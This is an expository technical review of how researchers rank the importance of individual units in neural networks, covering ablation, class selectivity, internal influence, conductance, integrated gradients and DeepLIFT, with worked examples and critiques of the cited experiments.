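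In this network, removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the class that suffers most. Both can be true because removing a unit that works for many classes can reduce accuracy a little on each, which adds up to a larger total loss. The size of a unit's weights was a useful predictor of both kinds of damage, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may explain why pruning by weight size works.

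Selectivity is less good at predicting *which* class will lose accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three copies of the network to predict this from a unit's selectivity for each class, then tested it on two other copies. It was right for only 38 percent of the units, though with 365 classes that still indicates a real relationship.

They then removed several units for the same class, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered that class's accuracy the most. Removing 5 units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, averaged over all classes, and removing 10 lowered it by over 40. Removing units at random made almost no difference.

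### The largest of 365 drops

Ranking units by their largest drop in accuracy on any class tends to overstate their effects, because it picks the largest of many noisy measurements. Suppose removing a unit has no real effect on any class but changes whether the network is right on 5 percent of images, with gains and losses equally likely. In a class of 200 images, about 10 images change. The difference between losses and gains then has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2 images, which is 1.6 percentage points. Most classes therefore change by no more than a point or two. But across 365 classes, the largest drop averages about 2.9 standard deviations, so removing this unit appears to lower accuracy on some class by nearly 5 points.

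The bias is always upward, because taking the maximum favours classes where chance added to the damage. The bias grows with more classes and fewer images. Zhou and colleagues also tested networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50 validation images for each. The same calculation there gives a drop of about 10 points from chance alone.

The drops for the bed and waterfall units are too large for this objection to apply, since 23 points is 46 images out of 200 and 50 points is 100. The finding that removing any one of more than half the units lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 points is less secure, because it depends on how many predictions each removal changes. If each removal changed 20 percent of predictions instead of 5, chance would produce drops of about 9 points. The greedy removals also overstate the damage somewhat, since Zhou and colleagues chose the units and measured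 the drop on the same validation images. Comparing them with random removals doesn't correct for this, because the random units weren't selected for their effect on those images.

Another of their experiments gives a better control. The units of a layer are the axes of a space in which each image is a point. Zhou and colleagues rotated these axes at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of units. They measured the largest class drop for these mixtures too, so the same upward bias applies. Removing single units still caused clearly larger drops than removing random mixtures. The control is imperfect because removing a mixture may change fewer predictions, which would also produce less noise. But the result is good evidence that class information is concentrated in single units to some extent, and that the pattern isn't just a result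 of selecting the largest drop.

### Ranking on some images, testing on others

A simple way to avoid the bias is to rank the units on one set of images and measure the loss of accuracy on another. Bau and colleagues did this with a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer separately and ranked them by how much accuracy for one class fell on the training images. Then they removed groups of units and measured accuracy on held-out images.

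A balanced two-way test measures the network's accuracy on each class. For ski resorts, the network has to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, and each side counts for half of the score, so always giving the same answer scores 50 percent. The full network scores 81.4 percent. Removing the four most important units lowers this to 64.0 percent. Those four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, according to a comparison of where each unit is most active with the objects that a separate model finds in the image.

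| Units kept in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against the rest, % | All 365 classes, % |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All except the top 20 for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the top 20 for ski resorts | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Chance | 50 | 0.27 |

Removing the top 20 units leaves the network barely able to recognise ski resorts but lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. The top 20 were evidently a reasonable choice as a group, even though the ranking came from removing units one at a time, which doesn't account for redundancy between them. Bau and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the experiment for each of the 365 classes. Removing a class's own top 20 units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0 percent on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

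If only the ski resort class matters, 492 of the 512 units can be removed. Removing the lowest-ranked units can even raise accuracy for that class. But removing the same 492 units lowers accuracy over all classes to 2.1 percent, which is equivalent to recognising about eight classes perfectly and the others never. A ranking for one class therefore gives little information about which units the other classes need. Gradient methods can also identify the units most relevant to a class, without removing any, but their rankings have the same limitation.

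The balanced score of 77.7 percent shows that the 20 units carry much of the information that separates ski resorts from other scenes, but not necessarily that the cut-down network behaves like the full one on ski resorts. Networks that behave very differently can get similar balanced scores. A network that recognises 64 percent of ski resorts and correctly rejects 99 percent of other scenes gets 81.5 percent. Another that recognises 95 percent of ski resorts but also calls 40 percent of other scenes ski resorts gets 77.5 percent, though it would be useless for sorting photographs.

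The snow and tree units also help to explain why class selectivity was such a poor guide. A unit that responds to snow is useful for recognising ski resorts, but presumably also other snowy places, so it activates for several classes. Bau and colleagues found that units among the four most important for many classes best matched recognisable objects and materials, while units important to only one class, or to none, were harder to interpret. Much of what a class depends on is therefore shared with other classes, and an index that favours units specific to one class will tend to miss it.

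### Training networks to be less selective

Other ablation studies gave conflicting results. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) mentions one that found selective units to be unimportant when it removed them one at a time, but found them to be beneficial when it removed them in groups. In language networks, one study found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others, while another got ambiguous results from removing a well-known neuron that tracks sentiment.

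Leavitt and Morcos think ablation is partly to blame. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit, so it can show what this particular network relies on, but not whether training could have produced an equally good network without selective units. Redundancy between units can also hide the effect of removing one.

Their alternative is to change what the network learns. They add a term to the training loss:

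loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

The mean selectivity is the index above, averaged within each layer and then across layers, leaving out the output layer. Training minimises the loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α discourages it. They trained 20 copies of the network for each setting. Discouraging selectivity had these effects:

| Network and images | Selectivity reduced by a factor of | Change in test accuracy, points |
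|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | about 0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 20 | −2 |
| VGG-16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 |
| VGG-16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1 |

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the weakest encouragement that Leavitt and Morcos tried caused a significant drop, and the strongest cut accuracy from about 52 percent to about 25 percent. They conclude that networks don't need selective units to classify images well, and that more selectivity than a network learns by default lowers its accuracy.

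However, a network might reduce the index without giving up any class information by spreading a selective signal over several units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted mixture of them is. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixtures with the highest possible selectivity. These mixtures remained more selective than the single units, but they too became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. Class information evidently has to be available just before the output, though not necessarily in single units. This matters for the comparison with the earlier experiments because the bed and ski resort units both come from the last convolutional layer.

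A network can also lower a unit's selectivity by adding a constant to its output. A unit that averages 1 on waterfalls and 0 on all other scenes has a selectivity of 1. If its output were 10 higher on every image, the averages would be 11 and 10 and the selectivity only 1/21, or about 0.05. The next layer could subtract the 10, so no information would be lost. But Leavitt and Morcos also compared the networks' layers with canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations, changes of scale and added constants. By this measure, the penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from one another. The penalty had therefore changed what the layers represent, so tricks like these can't be the whole explanation.

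Even so, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the bed unit from a trained AlexNet makes the network much worse at recognising youth hostels. Leavitt and Morcos found that a network can often manage without such units if it never learns them. They changed the selectivity of all units at once, so their experiment can't rank one unit above another. Someone who wants to explain or prune an existing network needs evidence like that of Zhou and colleagues. Leavitt and Morcos's result is a reason not to assume that every good network must contain the units found in one trained network.

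How much a single unit matters to a class depends on training, even without a special penalty. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit reduced class accuracy less in networks trained with batch normalisation. The reduction was much smaller still with dropout, which randomly switched off half of a layer's channels in each training step. Dropout spread class information over the whole layer, while units in the preceding layer became more important to single classes.

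### Class-specific neurons in an audio model

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, applied the same combination of selectivity and removal to sound. They studied a transformer with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, trained to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings. Because its training used no class labels, the model was not directly trained to develop neurons for jazz or angry voices.

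Their measure of selectivity counts how often a neuron is active and ignores how strongly. For each class they take the share of recordings on which the neuron's activation is above zero, and divide these shares by their sum to get values p that add up to one. The score is the entropy of these values:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

A neuron active on only one class has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on ten classes has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. Kawamura and colleagues leave out rarely active neurons, keep the 1 or 2 percent with the lowest entropy, and assign them to the classes on which they are most often active.

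This gave an average of 102 neurons per class across eight collections of speech, music and everyday sounds, and nearly every class had some. A network of the same design, trained with labels on another set of sounds, had 55 per class and covered 87 percent of the classes. These numbers alone don't show that the neurons contribute to classification, because a rule that keeps the lowest 1 or 2 percent will find "specific" neurons in any network.

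The labels can also be misleading. Neurons assigned to coughing in one collection overlapped more with another collection's neurons for dogs than with its neurons for coughing. Kawamura and colleagues think this is because some coughs sound like barks.

They therefore set two groups of neurons to zero and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random neurons. One group was the 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness in a dataset of acted speech. Removing them lowered accuracy for both emotions and changed it only slightly for the other emotions, while random removals had smaller and more scattered effects. Zhou and colleagues had found the same pattern in images.

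The other group was the 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz. The full model classified both genres perfectly, and removing these neurons mainly improved accuracy on country and pop. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on them too much and misclassified other genres as a result. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence that classifying classical music and jazz depends on these neurons. Both tests removed whole groups, so they don't show whether the most selective neuron in a group is also the most important.

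### Are single neurons the right thing to rank?

Neurons can always be ranked by how much removing each one changes a class score, but how informative the ranking is depends on what the neurons do. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought that neurons in large networks were too muddled to study directly. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. If that is right, learning that a neuron matters to "dog" reveals little, because the same neuron may also respond to car fronts and Korean text. Many researchers switched to studying features that a second network learns to extract from the first.

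In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. One of its standard examples was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. On the new reading, described in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, both have a pointed, V-shaped outline, and the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron starts responding to related patterns during training. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

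In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron can have two main jobs but only one per pole. About 7 percent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how many of the weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

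In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but in a different model and by a different standard. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures aren't directly comparable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, gives a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project, and now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This comparison isn't exact either, because the tools have changed.

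According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples are still polysemantic. Hindustan Times also reports a concern that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. The same concern applies to class rankings. Removing the bed unit showed that the network relies on it to recognize youth hostels and bedrooms, but the test covered only 365 kinds of place, so it can't show how the unit affects other classes.

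Some of the newer evidence measures neurons' effects, which avoids having to decide what counts as one meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero on each run of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. A neuron's strong activations therefore account for most of its influence, so its muddled weak responses may not matter much to a ranking. The result doesn't mean that the model can do without 92.2 percent of its neurons, because different neurons are weak on different texts.

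They also used removal to test their written descriptions of neurons. Another model predicted a neuron's strong activations from its description. Using these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Most neurons had a single role or one that dominated their effects, though Tigges and colleagues say some are genuinely polysemantic.

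Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like an arbitrary mixture, but it adds "John" to the output both times. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

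The words "at once" are important because a neuron can still do one thing in one text and something else in another. This is less of a problem when ranking neurons by class, since a neuron's other functions may hardly come up if all the inputs belong to one class. An average over many classes would mix these functions together, which is another reason to measure each class separately.

In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using single neurons in practice. Neurons chosen for their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

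Facts are harder to attribute to single neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Removing one neuron at a time could therefore understate how much each one matters.

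## Averaging gradients over a class or along a path

Gradients take much less computation than removal, but they describe only tiny changes around one image. In 2018, two research groups tried to make gradients more informative by averaging many of them. A group mostly at Carnegie Mellon University averaged over images of the same class to get a score called internal influence. A group at Google developed a score called conductance, which averages over darkened copies of one image and also accounts for how much each unit's activation changes from copy to copy. The two scores can rank the same units differently.

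### Internal influence

Leino, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define a unit's influence as its average gradient:

Iₖ = average of ∂S/∂aₖ over inputs drawn from a distribution P

Using this formula requires three choices. The slice is the point where the network is cut in two, which determines which layer's units get scores. The quantity of interest, S, is the output to differentiate, such as the network's output for "cat". The distribution of interest, P, determines the inputs over which the gradient is averaged. If P is a single image, the influence is the ordinary gradient at that image. If P covers all cat images, the influence shows which units the network is sensitive to on cats in general.

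The quantity of interest can also be the difference between two classes' scores. Leino and colleagues use "sports car" minus "convertible" to find what makes VGG-16 choose the first over the second. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so features that support both classes equally cancel out. Suppose a wheel unit has a gradient of 3 for both classes, and a roof unit has 2 for "sports car" and −1 for "convertible". The wheel unit ranks first for "sports car" alone, but in the comparison it scores 0 and the roof unit scores 3. In the real network, the most influential channel of one middle layer responded mostly to the part of the image containing the top of the car, which is where the two kinds of car differ.

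An average over a class is useful only if the same units matter on most of its images. Leino and colleagues tested this on handwritten threes by setting units to zero in order of influence and recording how fast the class score fell. The score fell almost equally fast whether they ranked the units separately for each image or once for the whole class, so averaging lost little. But handwritten threes look much alike, and averaging may lose more on a class of varied photographs.

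They also prove that the average gradient is the only measure that meets three conditions: the influence of an input in a linear model is its weight, only inputs from P count, and mixing two distributions mixes the influences in the same proportions. Two further conditions extend the result to hidden units. But the condition on linear models already makes the score measure sensitivity rather than contribution, as the gradients do in the three-unit example near the start.

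### Class experts

If a few units hold most of a network's information about a class, the network should still recognise the class without the rest of the layer. Leino and colleagues tried this with VGG-16 on ImageNet. They averaged the gradients over images of one class, kept the α units with the largest positive influence and the β units with the largest negative influence, and set all the others in the layer to zero. They call the reduced network a class expert. Bau and colleagues selected 20 units for ski resorts in a similar way, but ranked the units by ablation.

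The table gives recall, the share of a class's images that each network recognised, for five randomly selected classes. Precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, was 1.0 throughout.

| Class | Full network | Units chosen by activation | Units chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0 | 0.75 |
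| Pelican | 0.65 | 0 | 0.95 |

Choosing units by influence clearly works better than choosing the most active ones. It's less clear that the experts recognise these classes better than the full network does. Leino and colleagues turn a network with 1,000 outputs into a yes-or-no test for chainsaws by comparing the probability of "chainsaw" with the sum of all the other probabilities, so the answer is yes only if "chainsaw" gets more than half of the total. A photograph with 40 percent for "chainsaw" and less than 1 percent for every other class counts as a miss, even though the network's best guess is right.

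Zeroing most of a layer changes how the probability is spread, so it can push many images over the threshold without making the network better at telling chainsaws from other things. Lowering the full network's threshold could have the same effect. The full network had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.14, so there was probably room to lower its threshold before false alarms appeared. A fair comparison would tune that threshold as carefully as the number of units in the expert.

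### How many units, and tuned on which images?

Leino and colleagues chose α and β for each class by trying many combinations and keeping the best. They don't mention using separate images for this. If they measured recall on the same images they used to choose α and β, the reported values are somewhat too high, just as the largest of 365 drops in accuracy is, because picking the highest of many measurements favors those that are high by chance. This bias is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.14 to 0.71, but it could easily account for a few hundredths.

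Recall measured on ImageNet's 50 validation images per class would always be a multiple of 0.02. The experts' recall takes values such as 0.71 and 0.95, so it must come from some other set of images, possibly the training images.

For one class, Leino and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for 80 combinations of α and β. The highest score is 0.92, with 480 units, but 40 units are enough for 0.82. Forty units are about 1 percent of a layer with 4,096 units, the width of VGG-16's large fully connected layers. The full network's F1 scores on the five classes above are between 0.25 and 0.79, so 1 percent of the units can plausibly match the full network, though the same reservation about the threshold applies.

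The labels of that table are probably swapped. As printed, the 40 units that the network keeps all lower the probability of the class, and such a network seems unlikely ever to give the class more than half of the total probability. With the labels reversed, the 40 units would be those with the largest positive influence, which makes much more sense.

In a follow-up study, *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) chose the units more carefully to correct classifiers that predict one of two classes more often than it occurs. They chose the α and β that minimised this bias without raising the error on the training images. On test images, accuracy rose from 93.0 to 94.0 percent and the bias fell from 1.8 to 0.4 percentage points for a VGG-16 that tells birds from frogs. For one that predicts whether people rated a face as attractive, accuracy rose from 79.6 to 79.9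 percent and the bias fell from 7.7 to 0.2 points.

These gains in accuracy are much smaller than the gains in recall in the table, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The study is also weak evidence for averaging gradients, because it ranks the units just before the final layer. The score is a weighted sum of those units' activations, so the gradient for each unit is its weight, and the method amounts to keeping the units with the largest weights.

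Medical images provide a better argument for class experts. Leino and colleagues trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease from 1 to 5. The only visible sign of grade 2 is microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. The network recognised about 15 percent of grade 2 images, and a class expert built from its influential units did better. Leino and colleagues then trained a second network on images blurred slightly to remove the microaneurysms. It recognised no grade 2 images and put 95 percent of them in grade 1. No choice of influential units produced an expert that recognised any, even when the researchers accepted lower precision. The procedure therefore seems to work only if the network has learned something about the class.

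### Following an image out of the dark

Averaging gradients over a class doesn't solve saturation, because if the score is flat on most images of the class, the average gradient is close to zero too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, showed how common saturation is. They took 30 random ImageNet photographs and gradually raised the brightness of each from black to normal while recording the output of Inception, a 22-layer image network. The probability of the top class levelled off for all 30, and for most of them at a fifth of the normal brightness. The class score before softmax also levelled off, so softmax alone can't be the cause.

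In one example, the network classifies a photograph as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.994. The pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997. At low brightness, where the probability was still rising, the pixels with the largest gradients were on the camera itself.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole series of darkened images. Let x be the image and x′ the baseline, an input without information such as a black image. For pixel i,

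IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ over the straight line from x′ to x

The scores of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. To see why, suppose the image brightens in many small steps. In each step, the score changes by approximately the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in pixel value. Adding up these changes gives the total change in the score, and the approximation becomes exact as the steps shrink. Practical calculations usually use between 20 and 300 steps.

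### From pixels to hidden units

Two years later, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended this to hidden units. By the chain rule, a pixel's gradient is a sum over the units of any layer that lies between the pixels and the score:

∂S/∂xᵢ = Σₖ ∂S/∂aₖ × ∂aₖ/∂xᵢ

Each term is the part of the pixel's effect that passes through unit k. Putting only that term into the formula for integrated gradients, and adding up over all the pixels, gives the unit's conductance. Write t for the brightness, which goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The sum of ∂aₖ/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) over the pixels is the rate at which the activation changes with brightness, so the formula simplifies to

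Cₖ = ∫ ∂S/∂aₖ × daₖ/dt dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

Conductance multiplies each small change in the unit's activation by the gradient at that point on the path and adds up the products. The three gradient scores for hidden units differ mainly in how they use this change. Gradient times activation multiplies the whole activation by the gradient at the end of the path, and internal influence leaves the activation out.

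Completeness carries over from pixels to units. The sum of conductances over a layer is

Σₖ Cₖ = ∫ Σₖ ∂S/∂aₖ × daₖ/dt dt = ∫ dS/dt dt = S(x) − S(x′)

The middle step uses the chain rule again, which requires every path from the input to the score to pass through the layer. If a skip connection bypasses the layer, the conductances add up to less or more than the change in the score, and the difference is the connection's contribution.

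### Three examples with a single unit

Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the differences with tiny networks in which a layer has only one unit. Two of the examples contain mistakes that are easy to correct.

The paper illustrates saturation with a unit a = 2x, where x rises from 0 to 1. It gives the output as max(a, 1) and says that the output has saturated at 1. But at a = 2, max(a, 1) is 2 and its gradient with respect to a is 1. The numbers fit if the output is min(a, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and then stays at 1. At the end of the path, gradient times activation is then 0 × 2 = 0, while conductance includes the first half and gives 1.

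The overshooting example uses the same function as the ReLU example near the start, max(a − 1, 0), with a = x. The paper sets x slightly below 1 and claims a gradient of 1, but the gradient there is 0. The example works at x = 1.1, where the output is 0.1 and gradient times activation is 1.1.

In the last example, a = −x and the output equals a. When x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, yet the unit's influence is +1. The table gives all the scores for the corrected examples, with the influence averaged along the path.

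| Example | Influence | Gradient times activation | Conductance | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overshoot | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The influence in the last row correctly indicates that raising the unit's activation would raise the output, though Dhamdhere and colleagues describe it as wrong. The unit lowers the output only because its activation is negative.

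Conductance matches ablation in all three rows because each layer has only one unit, which by completeness must get the whole change in the score. With two units, the measures can disagree, because conductance divides a fixed total among the units, whereas the effects of removing each unit separately can add up to more or less than that total. If S = min(a₁ + a₂, 1) and both activations rise from 0 to 1, both conductances are 0.5, but removing either unit alone has no effect because the other keeps the score at 1. If S = a₁ × a₂ instead, the conductances are again 0.5, but removing either unit lowers the score by 1.

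### Comparing the scores with ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with ablation on Inception. For each of 100 ImageNet validation images, they selected the ten highest-scoring channels and set each to zero in turn. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the channels' scores and the resulting drops in the class score for the top label. Unlike rank correlation, Pearson correlation depends on the values as well as their order. They did the same with a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

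| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation comes first in both columns, but Dhamdhere and colleagues regard its lead as an artefact. They argue that removing one channel while the others keep their values is like taking a derivative with a large step, which gives an advantage to a score based on the derivative at that point. They are right about the advantage, but it's a drawback only if ablation is the wrong standard. A score that imitates removal is the right one for someone who wants to know what will happen when a channel is removed.

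Another weakness of the image test is that the channels were selected separately for each score, so the correlations don't all describe the same channels. Each correlation also covers only the top ten channels, not the thousands below them. The test therefore can't show whether any of the scores correctly identifies the channels that are safe to remove.

Internal influence had low results partly because of how Dhamdhere and colleagues computed it. They averaged the gradient along the path from a black image to a single photograph, or from a blank text to a review. The formula allows this, but Leino and colleagues averaged over real images of a class when identifying class experts. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation on reviews to the lack of a factor representing the size and direction of the change. The numbers that represent words in this network are mostly negative,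 so leaving them out often reverses the sign.

They also counted how many channels they had to remove before Inception changed its answer. When they removed the channels with the highest conductance first, it took 3.7 of the 5,484 channels on average, and more than ten for only three of the 100 images. Removing the ten channels with the highest influence changed the answer for only five images. This is strong evidence that conductance is better than path-averaged influence at finding channels that matter to a single prediction. They don't give this count for gradient times activation, which would have been the more interesting comparison.

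### Choosing features for a new classifier

In their other test, Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for channels that matter to a whole class. They made four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five kinds of boat or five unrelated objects. They used about 30 images per class to score the channels and 20 for testing. They selected the channels with the highest total score for any of the five classes and trained a linear classifier on those channels alone. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent over all four sets, where guessing would give 20.

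| Score used to choose channels | 5 channels | 10 channels | 15 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |

Conductance performs best here. With at most 400 test images in total, the difference between two methods has a standard error of roughly 3.4 points for five channels and 2.4 points for twenty, if their mistakes are independent. Its 12-point lead over gradient times activation with five channels is therefore convincing, but its 3.4-point lead with twenty might be due to chance.

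The published version, *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2019), leaves the correlations with ablation out of its main text and adds a second test of this kind. The task was to sort questions by the type of answer they need, such as a number or a date. With five channels, conductance gave 86.58 percent, influence 80.58 and gradient times activation 73.16. With twenty, all four methods were between 91 and 94 percent. Influence did better than gradient times activation with five channels, so its poor results on images don't extend to every task.

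Both tests train a new classifier, so they measure how much information the chosen channels carry about the classes, which the original network may barely use. A channel that responds to grass could help a new classifier separate meerkats from toasters even if removing it wouldn't change any of Inception's answers. The tests therefore give good support for using conductance to choose features to reuse, but weaker support for using it to predict the effects of removing them.

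### Conductance for a whole class

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, tested conductance by removing units from the original network. They averaged each unit's conductance over the training images of a class in ResNet-152, a network with skip connections, and measured accuracy on separate test images as they removed more units. For the class "lemon", removing the highest-ranked units first from either an early convolutional layer or a fully connected layer near the end quickly destroyed the network's ability to recognise lemons.

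When they removed features in the convolutional layer starting from the bottom of the ranking, accuracy on lemons soon became very high, while the median accuracy over all classes fell below that for random removal. Accuracy on lemons is measured only on images of lemons, so a network that labels every image a lemon would score perfectly without being able to recognize them. The first experiment, in which accuracy on lemons collapsed, is therefore better evidence that the ranking is meaningful.

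When the ranking used conductance averaged over all classes, the order of removal made a large difference in the convolutional layer but very little in the fully connected one. Lundstrom and colleagues think importance is spread evenly over the units of the fully connected layer, as one might expect in a network with 1,000 classes.

They also show that a unit can receive a high share of the credit even when the network doesn't need it. Conductance is a sum over pixels, so one can restrict it to part of an image. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they removed the 1 percent of channels with the highest conductance for the area around the right-hand light. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attribution moved to the left-hand light. Evidently either light was enough for the classification, as in the example of min(a₁ + a₂, 1), where two sources share the credit and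 either is dispensable.

### A cheaper formula and a rival

Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation test to 100 images because their way of computing conductance was slow. They worked with the chain rule for units and pixels together. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, pointed out that this isn't necessary. They proved that total conductance is equal to the integral over t given earlier, which needs only the gradient for each unit and its activation at each step. With n steps,

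Cₖ ≈ Σ (gradient at step j) × (activation at step j − activation at step j − 1), for j = 1 to n

One forward and one backward pass per step are enough for all the units. They call this version neuron integrated gradients.

The activations in this formula follow whatever curve the brightening image produces. A tempting shortcut is to treat the hidden layer as the input and move its activations in a straight line, but the result can be different. The 2019 paper by Dhamdhere and colleagues gives an example with a₁ = x₁², a₂ = x₂ and S = √a₁ × a₂, which is x₁ × x₂. When both inputs rise from 0 to 1, each deserves half of the score by symmetry, and conductance gives each unit 1/2. A straight line through the hidden layer gives a₁ only 1/3 and a₂ 2/3. (The paper prints 2/3 for a₁ because it omits a factor of 1/2 in the derivative, but the conclusion is the same.)

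Shrikumar and colleagues then compared conductance with DeepLIFT, a method that also starts from a baseline but doesn't need a series of steps. In its simplest form, DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the total change in its output divided by the total change in its input. For min(a, 1) with a rising from 0 to 2, this ratio is 1/2. Multiplying it by the change in a, which is 2, gives 1, the same as conductance. A more complicated rule treats positive and negative inputs separately.

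The test used a network for handwritten digits. Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10 percent of units in a layer whose activations differed most from those on a black image, reset them all at once to their black-image values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores. The first two columns give the average error, which is meaningful only for comparing methods, and the last column gives the running time.

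| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient times change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, simple rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

This test should suit conductance, because the test uses the same baseline and removes many units together. Yet conductance was no more accurate than a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation, and it took at least 40 times as long, although better batching would make it faster. Shrikumar and colleagues reasonably warn against relying on the single gradient elsewhere, since saturation can make it fail, but their experiment gives no evidence that following the path better predicts the effect of removing units.

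DeepLIFT with its default rules was clearly the most accurate. Its main theoretical drawback is that it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. This matters less for ranking the units of a single network than for explaining which pixels a function depends on.

### Can one test judge both?

Sensitivity and contribution are different quantities, so no single test can show that one is better in general. A test that raises each activation slightly and measures the response would favour internal influence. A test that removes one unit from an otherwise unchanged network favours gradient times activation, and a test that requires the scores to add up to the total change in the output favours conductance. The example with a = −x shows that it can be misleading to call a score wrong because it fails a test for something else.

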